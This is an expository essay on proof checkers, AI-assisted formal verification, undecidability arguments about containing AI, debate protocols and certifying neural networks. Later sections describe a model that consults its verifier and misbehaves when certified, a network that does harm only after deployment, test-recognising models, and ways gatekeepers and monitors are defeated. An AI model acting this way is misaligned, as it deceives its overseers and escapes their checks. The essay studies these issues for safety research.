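A termination tool has to find its own argument for each verdict, whereas a proof checker relies on whoever makes the claim to supply a proposed proof. This proof is a finite list of statements in a fixed theory, which the checker goes through line by line. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of the theory's rules. The checker accepts if every line passes and the last line is the claim, and rejects otherwise.

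The checker always finishes, because a proof is a finite list of lines and each line needs only a mechanical test. If the theory proves only truths, the checker never accepts a false claim. But it rejects even a true claim if the supplied text does not prove it, so a rejection counts as an abstention.

Who wrote a proof doesn't affect whether it passes the check, so a language model's errors waste only time, as with RAINFALL. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately.

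Finding a proof is as hard as before, and proofs can be very long. No program can compute, from the text of a claim, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. With such a limit, a program could decide whether any claim is a theorem by checking every text up to that length.

### A certificate for a loop

Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction:

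```
while x is not equal to y:
    if x > y:   x = x - y
    otherwise:  y = y - x
```

Suppose somebody claims that this loop ends whenever x and y start as whole numbers of at least 1. As evidence, they supply the ranking function x + y and an invariant, which is a statement that holds at the start and that every pass keeps true. The invariant here is "x and y are both at least 1". A checker then has four things to confirm:

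1. The invariant holds at the start. The claim assumes this.
2. Each pass preserves the invariant. If x is greater than y, the new x is x − y, which is at least 1. The other case is the same with the letters exchanged.
3. The ranking function is never negative while the invariant holds. In fact, x + y is at least 2.
4. Each pass lowers the ranking function. It falls by the smaller of the two numbers, which is at least 1.

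For example, starting with x = 12 and y = 18, the sum goes from 30 to 18 to 12, and the loop stops with both numbers at 6.

Without the invariant, the fourth check correctly fails, because if x = 5 and y = 0, each pass subtracts 0 and the loop never ends. The check also fails if the claimant offers x as the ranking function, since x stays the same whenever y is larger. In that case the checker rejects the evidence even though the loop ends.

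These four checks involve only sums and comparisons of whole numbers, and a program can decide any such statement. If a loop multiplies its variables together, the checks can become undecidable, and the claimant may have to supply proofs for them too.

In the programming language Dafny, programmers write invariants and ranking functions into the code, and an automatic solver tries to check them. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that most developers have never learned the logic they need for this. It also mentions CompCert, a C compiler whose correctness proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. For decades, obstacles like these kept most projects from using formal verification, the practice of proving that software meets a precise specification.

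### Proofs for 123 libraries

The standard example of how much work supplying a proof can take is seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's AI system Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and check for crashes. Each test enters a library at a particular point, and the verification project turned 239 of these tests into theorems.

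EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports theorems showing that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The theorems apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V, a type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, the proof checker used for the fifth Busy Beaver value, checked them.

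The proof covers every possible input within the size limit. The number of such inputs is finite but has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzz test can try only a tiny sample of them.

The proofs don't cover larger inputs, other ways of entering the libraries, or programs with several threads. A library could also return a wrong answer without violating any theorem, as long as it doesn't fail an assertion in the test. Claude patched bugs it found, so some of the theorems are about repaired code. The 123 successes alone do not show how often the method works, because there were also targets that Claude could not prove. Anthropic is publishing specifications for those too.

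The work took a few weeks, but the comparison with seL4 makes it look more impressive than it is, because the seL4 proofs establish much more than the absence of crashes. They show that the kernel does what its specification describes. In August 2026 the verification company Proofcraft (2026) also completed a proof, for 64-bit Arm processors, that the kernel prevents applications from learning information without authorisation.

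*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) is a closer match. Its AI agents, at Google DeepMind, proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read old messages. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and apply to the unmodified machine code.

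Proofs about machine code need fewer assumptions than proofs about source code. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that nobody has to trust the compiler, and that one method works for programs in many languages. Leip's team published a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

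A proof checker guarantees that the proof establishes the theorem, but somebody still has to check that the theorem is the one people care about. In the libsignal project, this means trusting about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of what each machine instruction does. That is a small fraction of 6.5 million lines but still a lot to read carefully, and a mistake in it could make a correct proof worthless.

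Miranda (2026) argues in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, and that no formal test can establish whether a statement captures what somebody meant. Miranda adds that AI agents mostly cannot yet write theorems that cover everything a program is supposed to do. The 123-library project avoids much of this difficulty by taking its specifications from existing tests, but it therefore proves only what those tests check.

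Bugs can also lie in code that the theorem leaves out. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* recounts how ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. Someone then used Claude to fuzz-test it. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified application code but revealed two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the supporting code that a compiled Lean program needs to run. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a similar gap in its work on a blockchain, where a proof about a model of the system can miss bugs if the real code differs from the model.

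The checkers accepted only valid proofs, so these failures don't count against them. But a user learns very little from the word "verified" until they know which statement was proved.

### True claims without usable proofs

Even a perfect specification may be true of a program and have no proof. Case and Ralston (2016), in *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs &amp; Many Resultant Subtleties*, show that this can happen with programs that are easy to understand. Take any program p that answers on infinitely many inputs and any suitable theory T that proves only truths, and write:

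```
program q(x):
    look for x steps for a proof in T that q and p compute the same function
    if the search finds one:  return p(x) + 1
    otherwise:                return p(x)
```

If T had such a proof, the search would find it for every large enough x. For those x, q would differ from p wherever p answers, so T would have proved a false statement. So T has no such proof, the search always fails, and q computes the same function as p. A proof checker for T can never accept this claim, even though q is only slightly longer and slower than p and its structure is easy to see.

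The argument assumes that T proves only truths. In Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, the same kind of assumption distinguishes a grader from the people who trust it. Here, though, the unprovable program is easy to avoid, because anyone who needs a certified program can use p instead.

Blass and Gurevich found a different limit in *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants*. They use a program that consists of a single loop with no loops inside it. Its three variables start at 0, and its only arithmetic is adding 1, doubling, and halving with the remainder dropped. The program never halts. To prove this with an invariant, one needs a set of states that contains every state the program reaches from the start and no state from which it would halt.

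Blass and Gurevich designed the loop so that these two groups of states are inseparable. They start with a function that turns one sentence of arithmetic into another. Applying it repeatedly to a particular starting sentence produces exactly the sentences that PA proves. Applying it repeatedly to any sentence reaches a particular final sentence exactly when PA refutes the sentence it was applied to. They then encode this process as a Turing machine and the machine as a loop. No computable set contains all the provable sentences and none of the refutable ones, so every invariant that works is undecidable.

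Tools that search only for invariants whose membership a program can test, such as intervals or the regular sets used in the Busy Beaver project, will therefore fail on this loop however long they run. A proof checker may still succeed, because the set of all states the program reaches is always an invariant, and a proof can describe that set with a formula. The checker only has to check the reasoning about the formula, not decide which states belong to the set.

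### Is checking easier than writing?

Many proposals for supervising advanced AI systems assume that people can check work they could not have done themselves. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that verification is not in general easier than generation. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no program can correctly determine whether every given program halts.

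One reply is that a reviewer doesn't have to accept every program. A programmer who wants a program to halt will write one that obviously halts, and a reviewer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back. On this view, the halting example shows that checking is hard when the author may be hiding a problem, or at least doesn't care whether the program is easy to check.

Verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, partly because an attacker can hide a flaw anywhere, so the reviewer has to examine everything. But a true claim that the software has a flaw is usually easy to confirm, since whoever found the flaw can demonstrate an attack. AI systems could therefore help people review the work of other AI systems.

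Software may still be insecure when reviewers run out of objections, because "this program has no flaw" is a claim of the same form as "this program never halts". Sceptics also argue that if some flaws were unrecognisable even when pointed out, people would rarely learn of them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that none exist. In response, one can look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm. Some entries in a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour were fairly easy for laypeople to understand once someone explained the trick.

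The reply is strongest for software with a formal specification, where a reviewer can insist on a proof and an honest author can often supply one. The 2026 projects suggest that this is now true of far more software than it was a few years ago. The reply is less convincing for research plans or advice, which nobody knows how to state as theorems. A reviewer who sends back whatever they cannot check may also have to reject the most capable system available, if nobody can prove much about it.

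### AI systems that carry proofs

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that powerful AI systems should run only if they come with a proof that they meet requirements set by people. The basic idea, known as proof-carrying code, dates from the 1990s. The owner of a computer states a safety policy, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys it, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

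Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people could let an untrusted AI system write both the program and the proof, and rely only on a short checker, because a proof's validity does not depend on its author's honesty. However intelligent the system is, it cannot prove a false statement in a theory that proves only truths. They also want hardware that operates only if it receives the required proofs. They conclude that this is the only approach that would guarantee control of AI systems more capable than people.

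A trained neural network does not come with an argument that it is safe, because nobody wrote it with one in mind. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using AI to work out what the network has learned, rewrite this as ordinary code, and prove theorems about the code. This would extend the advice to choose a provable program to trained systems.

Their prediction that AI would make proofs much easier to produce has held up well. The proofs about compression code and messaging protocols provide less support for the rest of the plan, because "does not harm people", unlike "no memory error", has no exact definition that a checker could use. A theorem about physical events would also depend on a model of the world, which could be wrong in ways that no proof checker would detect. Undecidability is a lesser problem, because the plan requires proofs only for the systems that people decide to run.

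### Debate before a limited judge

Without a formal proof, a judge may have to rely on weaker evidence. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, each arguing for a different answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives a version with a mathematical guarantee.

They consider a computation of T steps in which some steps ask for a human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. Debater A claims that the computation ends in "yes", and debater B disputes it. In the simplest version, every judgement has a fixed answer and the debate has three stages:

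1. A writes out a record of the whole computation.
2. B names one step that is supposedly wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is correct, A wins. Otherwise, B wins.

If A's claim is true, A can write a correct record, and any step that B names will pass. If the claim is false, a record that ends in "yes" must contain a wrong step, and B can find it by doing the computation. An honest debater therefore always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs little more time than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge checks only one step, even in a computation of a million steps. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge can work quickly.

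In this version, the judge can look at a small part of the record. In another version, A describes the state of the computation at its midpoint, B chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this until one step is left, which takes about twenty rounds for a computation of a million steps.

The computation can consist of checking a long argument that A supplies. Debate then extends proof checking to arguments that are too long for the judge to read and that depend partly on human judgement. Complexity theorists have shown that a weak verifier can check the work of a single, very powerful prover, but their main theorems fail when the computation can consult a black box such as human judgement, so the competition between debaters is essential.

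People often disagree, so a second protocol treats each judgement as a probability. Suppose A is analysing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves one study out as flawed and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would agree with that decision. If B objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the share who agree to A's estimate.

The guarantee then requires the result to be robust, meaning that if every probability changes by at most ε, the probability of a final "yes" must change by less than Kε, for some constant K. An average of many people's answers meets this condition with a small K, but a test of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd does not, because changing one answer reverses the result. When the condition holds, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that probability.

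The number of human judgements depends on K but not on the length of the computation, and it can still be huge. With K = 1, the sample size in the published protocol is about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and Irving's team presumably did not try to make the number small. They also proved a version of this theorem in Lean, with different constants.

The theorems assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are a good standard. They also cover only computations whose steps a person could in principle check from a written record. In addition, a dishonest debater may be able to quickly produce an "obfuscated argument", which contains an error that an honest opponent would need exponential time to locate. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to name the faulty step.

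In 2025 the same three researchers proposed another protocol, prover-estimator debate, to reduce this problem. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. An honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent, provided small errors in the estimates do not change the answer much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which debate helped judges answer questions about articles that only the debaters could read. The results are encouraging, but the experiments did not test whether training produces debaters that find the winning honest strategy on much harder questions.

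### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, has looked for evidence that is weaker than proof but does not require an opponent. It starts from the idea that when something extremely unlikely happens in mathematics, there is usually a reason. In February 2025 ARC published a precise version of this idea, the computational no-coincidence conjecture.

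The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits, with no two inputs giving the same output. Call a circuit special if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. A random circuit is very unlikely to be special. There are 2<sup>2n</sup> inputs that end in n zeros, and about one in 2<sup>n</sup> of their outputs should also end in n zeros, which makes about 2<sup>n</sup> such outputs. If the outputs behaved like independent random strings, the probability of having no such outputs would be about e<sup>−2<sup>n</sup></sup>. For n = 10, this is about one in 10<sup>445</sup>.

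According to the conjecture, there is a fast checker that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice and meets two conditions:

- for every special circuit, some advice makes the checker accept;
- for at least 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

"Fast" and "short" mean polynomial in the size of the circuit. The advice is meant to point out the structure that makes the circuit special, but it need not be a proof. An ordinary proof checker never accepts a false claim and may reject true ones. ARC's checker would have to accept every true claim of this kind, given the right advice, and could be wrong about up to 1% of random circuits.

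ARC published the statement as a conjecture. If every special circuit had a short, quickly checkable proof that it was special, a checker for those proofs would meet both conditions. Refuting the conjecture would therefore show that some special circuits have no such proof. That would imply that P is not equal to NP, which is the best-known conjecture in complexity theory.

ARC is interested in neural networks, which may behave in surprisingly regular ways without anyone being able to prove it. Even if the conjecture is true, much more would be needed to apply it to them. It does not provide a method for finding the advice, and the 99% refers to random circuits, so an adversary who could choose the circuit might pick one on which the checker is wrong.

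## Testing an AI program for harm: Alfonseca and colleagues, and their critics

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no grader can decide, for every AI program that comes without a proof of safety, whether running it will harm people. They conclude that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far surpasses the best human minds.

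### Run any program, then do harm

The argument supposes that someone has already defined harm exactly. A function Harm takes a program and its input, and returns "true" if running the program on that input would harm humans. A second function, Control, lets the program run if and only if Harm returns "false". Alfonseca and colleagues then describe this program:

```
program HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I
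    do something that harms humans
```

T can be any Turing machine. It only computes and has no contact with the outside world, so the first line harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I, so a total and sound grader for harm would solve the halting problem. The proof of Rice's theorem uses the same construction, with squaring a number in place of the harmful act.

As with halting, a simulation eventually confirms any harm, but no method confirms every case of harmlessness. Some other rules are worse in this respect, as Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows for a gatekeeper that judges programs written by an AI assistant. One rule is that a program's output must not depend on a secret bit. Let A be any program, and consider two others:

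```
program Leak(secret):
    run A
    print secret

program Stall(secret):
    if secret is 1:  run A
    print 0
```

Leak obeys the rule if and only if A runs forever. Stall breaks the rule if and only if A runs forever, because Stall then prints 0 for one value of the secret and nothing for the other. No method can confirm every case of non-halting, so none can confirm every case of obedience to this rule or every violation of it. Pérez-Acle proves the same for the rule that a program must eventually answer every request.

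### Why a superintelligence is supposed to bring in arbitrary programs

Applying the theorem to a superintelligence requires further assumptions, because HaltHarm is not one. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence and its world are arbitrarily complex. The superintelligence must then be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which runs any program it receives as input, and the world may present the superintelligence with any such input. They also assume that the superintelligence can take at least one harmful action. Predicting whether it will do harm then includes predicting what HaltHarm does for every T and I.

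Alfonseca and colleagues reject the usual remedy of considering only programs that are easy to verify. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence has to take in the state of the world to help with problems like epidemics and climate change. The range of verified software has grown greatly since 2021, as proofs about 123 open-source libraries and the Signal protocol show. But those proofs establish much narrower properties than "does not harm humans".

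Alfonseca and colleagues also point to the Busy Beaver contest. When they wrote, about 40 five-state machines were still unsettled, and they reasoned that AI programs should be harder to judge because they are far more complicated. The bbchallenge collaboration has since settled all of those machines. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. Nobody has been able to prove whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts, but people have proved things about programs thousands of times larger.

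Any laptop that can run Python also meets this assumption, apart from its limited memory, so the assumption is not specific to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that these will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That worry is reasonable, but it comes from what such a system might be able to do, not from computability theory.

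### Errors, refusals and interception

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that a test for harm can, at best, have an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. (The 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* has the same theorem without this remark.) Their conclusion overlooks graders that abstain. A grader that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless never lets a harmful one through, though it also blocks some harmless ones.

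The title is therefore stronger than the theorem, since a gatekeeper can contain every program by blocking them all. The theorem rules out only a gatekeeper that always decides and that admits all the harmless programs and no others. Pérez-Acle points out that gatekeepers seldom need to do that. They need a checkable list that includes every program they must admit and no forbidden program, and the list can include or omit any other harmless program. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for extending the Linux kernel, admits only extensions that it can prove safe.

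Another option is to let a program run and intercept harmful actions as they occur. A monitor that blocks the harmful act in the second line of HaltHarm makes the program harmless without predicting whether T halts. The theorem is easy to prove because the harmful act is a single, recognisable operation, which also makes it easy to block. Interception is much harder when harm results from a series of actions that each look harmless.

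### A judge, a verifier and a model that consults it

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, adapt the argument to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. They distinguish outer alignment, which means specifying the right objective, from inner alignment, which means that the system actually follows it. Their theorem is about inner alignment, so they assume that the objective is already written as a program. An earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), contains the same main argument.

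That program is a judge J, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable for that input. For every input, J approves at least one output, and for some input x, it rejects some output y. A verifier V takes the text of a model and the text of J. It is supposed to return "aligned" if J would approve the model's output on every input, and "misaligned" otherwise.

A model M can defeat V by consulting it:

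```
program M(i):
    if i is x and V(M, J) is "aligned":  return y
    otherwise:                           return an output that J approves
```

M is a diagonal program, so either verdict V gives on it is wrong. If V may abstain, it can abstain on M, and M is then an aligned model that V has failed to certify.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they are rephrasing established theorems, and that their formal proof could simply restate Rice's theorem. Their own contribution is to propose that engineers build alignment into a system's architecture, because no test can establish it for an arbitrary finished system.

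### Verified parts, filters and forced halting

One way to do this is to start with a few parts that provably have the desired property and combine them in ways that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so any finite stack of layers always finishes.

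In this example, parts that halt easily combine into a program that halts, but harmless parts often do not guarantee a harmless program. A component that finds people's addresses and one that writes persuasive letters may each be acceptable, but together they make a tool for fraud. Most of the work would be finding combinations that preserve alignment.

Melo and colleagues' second proposal is an output filter:

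```
program F(i):
    o = M(i)
    if J(i, o) is "true":  return o
    otherwise:             return an output that J approves
```

J approves every output of F for any M that always finishes, so nobody has to verify M. For example, a network might output a confidence score for whether an image shows a cat. If the score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, a filter can replace any value above 1 with 1 and any value below 0 with 0.

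The filter increases running time, and the substitute outputs may be useless. The whole difficulty is now in writing J, which nobody knows how to do for most purposes. If J checks one output at a time, it may accept every step of a harmful plan.

The filter cannot check an output that never arrives, so Melo and colleagues also want to force systems to halt. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of pieces. An agent puts the model inside another loop, where each output leads to an action whose result becomes part of the next input. This outer loop needs a limit too. Melo and colleagues suggest a global counter that eventually moves the system into a final state, or a small set of final states, that it cannot leave. These states should be few enough, perhaps 32, for specialists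 to examine each one.

They claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable as well. That is true only with a further condition, as this program shows:

```
program K(n):
    run A for n steps
    if A has stopped:  return a forbidden output
    otherwise:         return a harmless output
```

K halts on every input, but it returns a forbidden output on some input if and only if A halts. No program can decide for every such K whether it is safe, in line with Rice's result for programs that always halt. Setting a single time limit for all inputs makes the question decidable, because a program can read only a limited part of its input within that limit. This leaves finitely many cases, though usually far too many to check one by one.

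Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system an objective of the form U = R − C, where R is the reward for its current state and C is a penalty that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. They say this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system actually pursues U, which is again the question of inner alignment, whereas an external counter does not depend on what the system pursues.

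All these guarantees are for a system that does not change. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a self-rewriting AI system may become something the original check did not cover. No program can decide in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can remain valid only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

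This conclusion is too strong. A proof checker outside the system could allow only rewrites that come with a proof that they preserve the property. The system would have to give up some safe rewrites, but it could keep changing as long as it found ones it could prove safe. An output filter also keeps working after a rewrite if the new model always finishes and the system cannot alter the filter.

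### The Centre's reply: particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge, published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) within two months of the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. The reply was partly a reaction to press reports that presented the theorem as a proof that nobody can design complex AI systems without unintended consequences. If that were true, research on verification and AI safety would be pointless.

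CSER mainly objects that developers want to assess particular programs, while the theorem is about arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but there are proofs of Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Engineers can also write code that is easier to verify.

CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would have to run arbitrary programs. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and engineers could design an AI system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing the ones they do. CSER accepts that AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice and regards this as a serious source of risk.

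The distinction between particular and arbitrary programs is correct, and the success of termination tools on ordinary C programs supports it. CSER goes too far in saying that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Nobody designed Antihydra to be difficult, though no engineer wrote it for a practical task either. The advice to write code that is easy to verify is also hard to apply to current AI systems. Developers train a neural network rather than writing it line by line. Training searches a huge space of possible networks for one that scores well, and the score usually does not reward being easy to verify.

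### One program that runs whatever it receives

Assessing one particular program can still involve an undecidable family of questions, because there is a separate question for each input. Consider an interpreter:

```
program U(p):
    run p, and carry out every action it asks for
```

U is fixed and short, and engineers may understand every line of it. But "Will U do harm on input p?" has the same answer as "Will p do harm?", so a grader that was total and sound for all of U's inputs would be total and sound for all programs. *Turing Machines and Understanding Computational Complexity* (2012) makes the same point about halting, which is undecidable even for a single universal machine. The question may still be easy to answer for a particular input.

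Whether U is harmless on every input is a single question, and the answer is no, because somebody could give U a harmful program. Engineers can change that answer without understanding every possible program. They can let U run only programs that a sound gatekeeper has certified, or they can remove the harmful actions from U's reach. The seL4 kernel, an example of the second approach, runs whatever applications its users install, and the proofs about it hold for all of them because the kernel controls what each application can access. CSER's advice to build AI systems that do not run arbitrary code is therefore stricter than necessary.

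U can be a language model. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) show this in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, using a fixed version of Meta's Llama 4. They use a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that works on a string of symbols. It reads the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, deletes the first symbol and repeats. A list of 1,857 such rules is enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. The researchers found a prompt with which the model applies every rule correctly when its random choices are switched off. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) had done the same in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2,027 rules.

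The string must be able to grow without limit, and it is stored outside the model's context window, the text the model can read at once. Any real deployment limits the string's length. Lewandowski and colleagues also show that untrained networks with random weights can do the same, given a suitable encoding of the symbols. The ability to run any program is therefore not a sign of intelligence, and it does not make a system's behaviour unpredictable in general. For example, it is easy to predict what the Llama model will do if it simulates a program that stops after ten steps. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* nevertheless argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any AI model powerful enough will behave unpredictably.

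### Agents that resemble the interpreter

Coding agents are the deployed systems most like U. They write scripts, install packages that other people wrote, and run both on machines that may hold private files and have network access. When a user asks such an agent to run a script, the agent acts as an interpreter, though it sometimes refuses. An agent that follows instructions on web pages is similar, because the page serves as the program. Image classifiers and chatbots that can only return one reply of limited length are much less like U.

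Pérez-Acle gives three questions for deciding whether the unbounded theorem applies to a particular system:

1. Does the agent submit code in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time?
2. Is the rule about what the code does, as opposed to how it is written?
3. Must the gatekeeper have machine-checkable evidence for every verdict?

The theorem applies if all three answers are yes. Many systems limit running time, which makes the first answer no. A gatekeeper can then always judge the code correctly by running it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, until the time limit. Using an argument like Panigrahy and Sharan's about time limits, Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program.

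Programs that defeat a faster gatekeeper seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and 1.6% of them performed a forbidden operation. Running each program for eight steps missed 30% of the programs that performed one among the longest programs, but running it for 128 steps missed none. Random instructions are a poor model of the code that agents write, so these figures do not show how often a real gatekeeper would fail.

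Pérez-Acle also tested eight gatekeepers, each against a program written to defeat it. The one that ran the program for the whole time limit was always right. The other seven were wrong at every time limit. They included one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation and one that ran the program for half the allowed time.

### Could a trained model play the diagonal program?

An agent that can write code can write a diagonal program without being one itself. Pérez-Acle built diagonal programs against four simple, sound certifiers by adding fewer than a thousand characters to each certifier's text. No certifier approved the program built against it, and none of the programs performed the forbidden operation. Against a sound gatekeeper that may abstain, an agent can therefore use this trick only to get a harmless program refused. The trick is dangerous when the gatekeeper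 must return a verdict on every program and has less time than the program it is judging.

It would be much harder for the trained network itself to act as M in Melo and colleagues' proof. It would have to predict a particular grader's verdict on the exact version of the network that the grader examines, then misbehave if it predicted a pass and behave well if it predicted a fail. To run the grader, the network would need the grader's text, its own weights, and enough time and memory. Developers can keep the grader secret, or use one that needs more memory than the network has. Pérez-Acle proves that a grader that is always right about programs with a given amount of memory needs at least roughly that much memory itself. The network might also guess the verdict without running the grader, but a wrong guess could make the verdict correct.

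A network could instead use its own deployment as a sign that it has passed, and do harm only then. The claim "this network would do harm if deployed" is true whatever the grader returns, so a grader that returns "harmful" is right, and the network is not a diagonal program.

The same is true of a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Frontier models increasingly recognise tests, which requires only clues in the input, such as an unrealistic scenario, and not a prediction of any verdict. A correct verdict on such a model exists, and a better grader might find it by using more realistic tests or examining the network's internal workings. By contrast, no improvement lets a total grader return a correct verdict on its own diagonal program. In practice, test recognition may still be the bigger problem, because it can mislead any grader that relies on observed behaviour and can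 arise without anyone intending it.

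## Certifying a neural network

A grader can read a neural network itself as well as watch how it behaves. The network is a long list of numbers and a fixed sequence of operations on them, so one pass through it always finishes. If there are only finitely many possible inputs and the test always finishes too, a program can decide any claim of the form "every output passes this test" by running the network on each input. Neither the halting theorem nor Rice's theorem rules this out.

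### Too many inputs to list

This helps very little in practice. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>500</sup> possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens, about the length of a paragraph. If each of the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe had been a computer testing 10<sup>24</sup> prompts per second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered about one prompt in 10<sup>378</sup>.

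Small networks also have too many possible inputs to check one at a time. A network that reads five 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>160</sup> possible inputs, or about 10<sup>48</sup>, so a useful grader has to reason about many inputs at once. Panigrahy and Sharan's program with a time limit is another case where a claim is decidable but may take far too long to decide.

### What a ReLU network computes

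The best-studied networks consist of layers of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and adds a constant. Most nodes then apply a ReLU, which replaces a negative number with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. A ReLU is active if its input is positive.

If one knows which ReLUs are active, the network reduces to a linear formula. If linear inequalities also describe the input region and the forbidden outputs, then checking whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output means solving a system of linear inequalities, for which fast methods exist. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2<sup>n</sup> patterns of active and inactive ones, so a program can settle the question by trying them all, even if the inputs are real numbers and there are infinitely many of them. But 300 ReLUs can have about 10<sup>90</sup> patterns, which is too many to try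 in practice.

### Hiding a logic puzzle in a network

No method is likely to be fast on every ReLU network. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a witness that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, which is equivalent to the conjecture that P is not equal to NP.

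A standard NP-hard problem, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three parts each. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, turn such lists into networks. With different letters, their example is:

- A or B or B;
- not A, or B, or not C;
- not B, or C, or D.

The network has four inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It computes "not A" as 1 − A. For a clause with parts p, q and r, it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r), which is 1 if at least one part is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The output y is the sum of the clause values, so y = 3 means every clause is satisfied.

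| A, B, C, D | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last row is a way to cheat. If every input is ½, the parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so even a list that nobody can satisfy gets full marks. To prevent this, the network has a second kind of output, computed for each input x:

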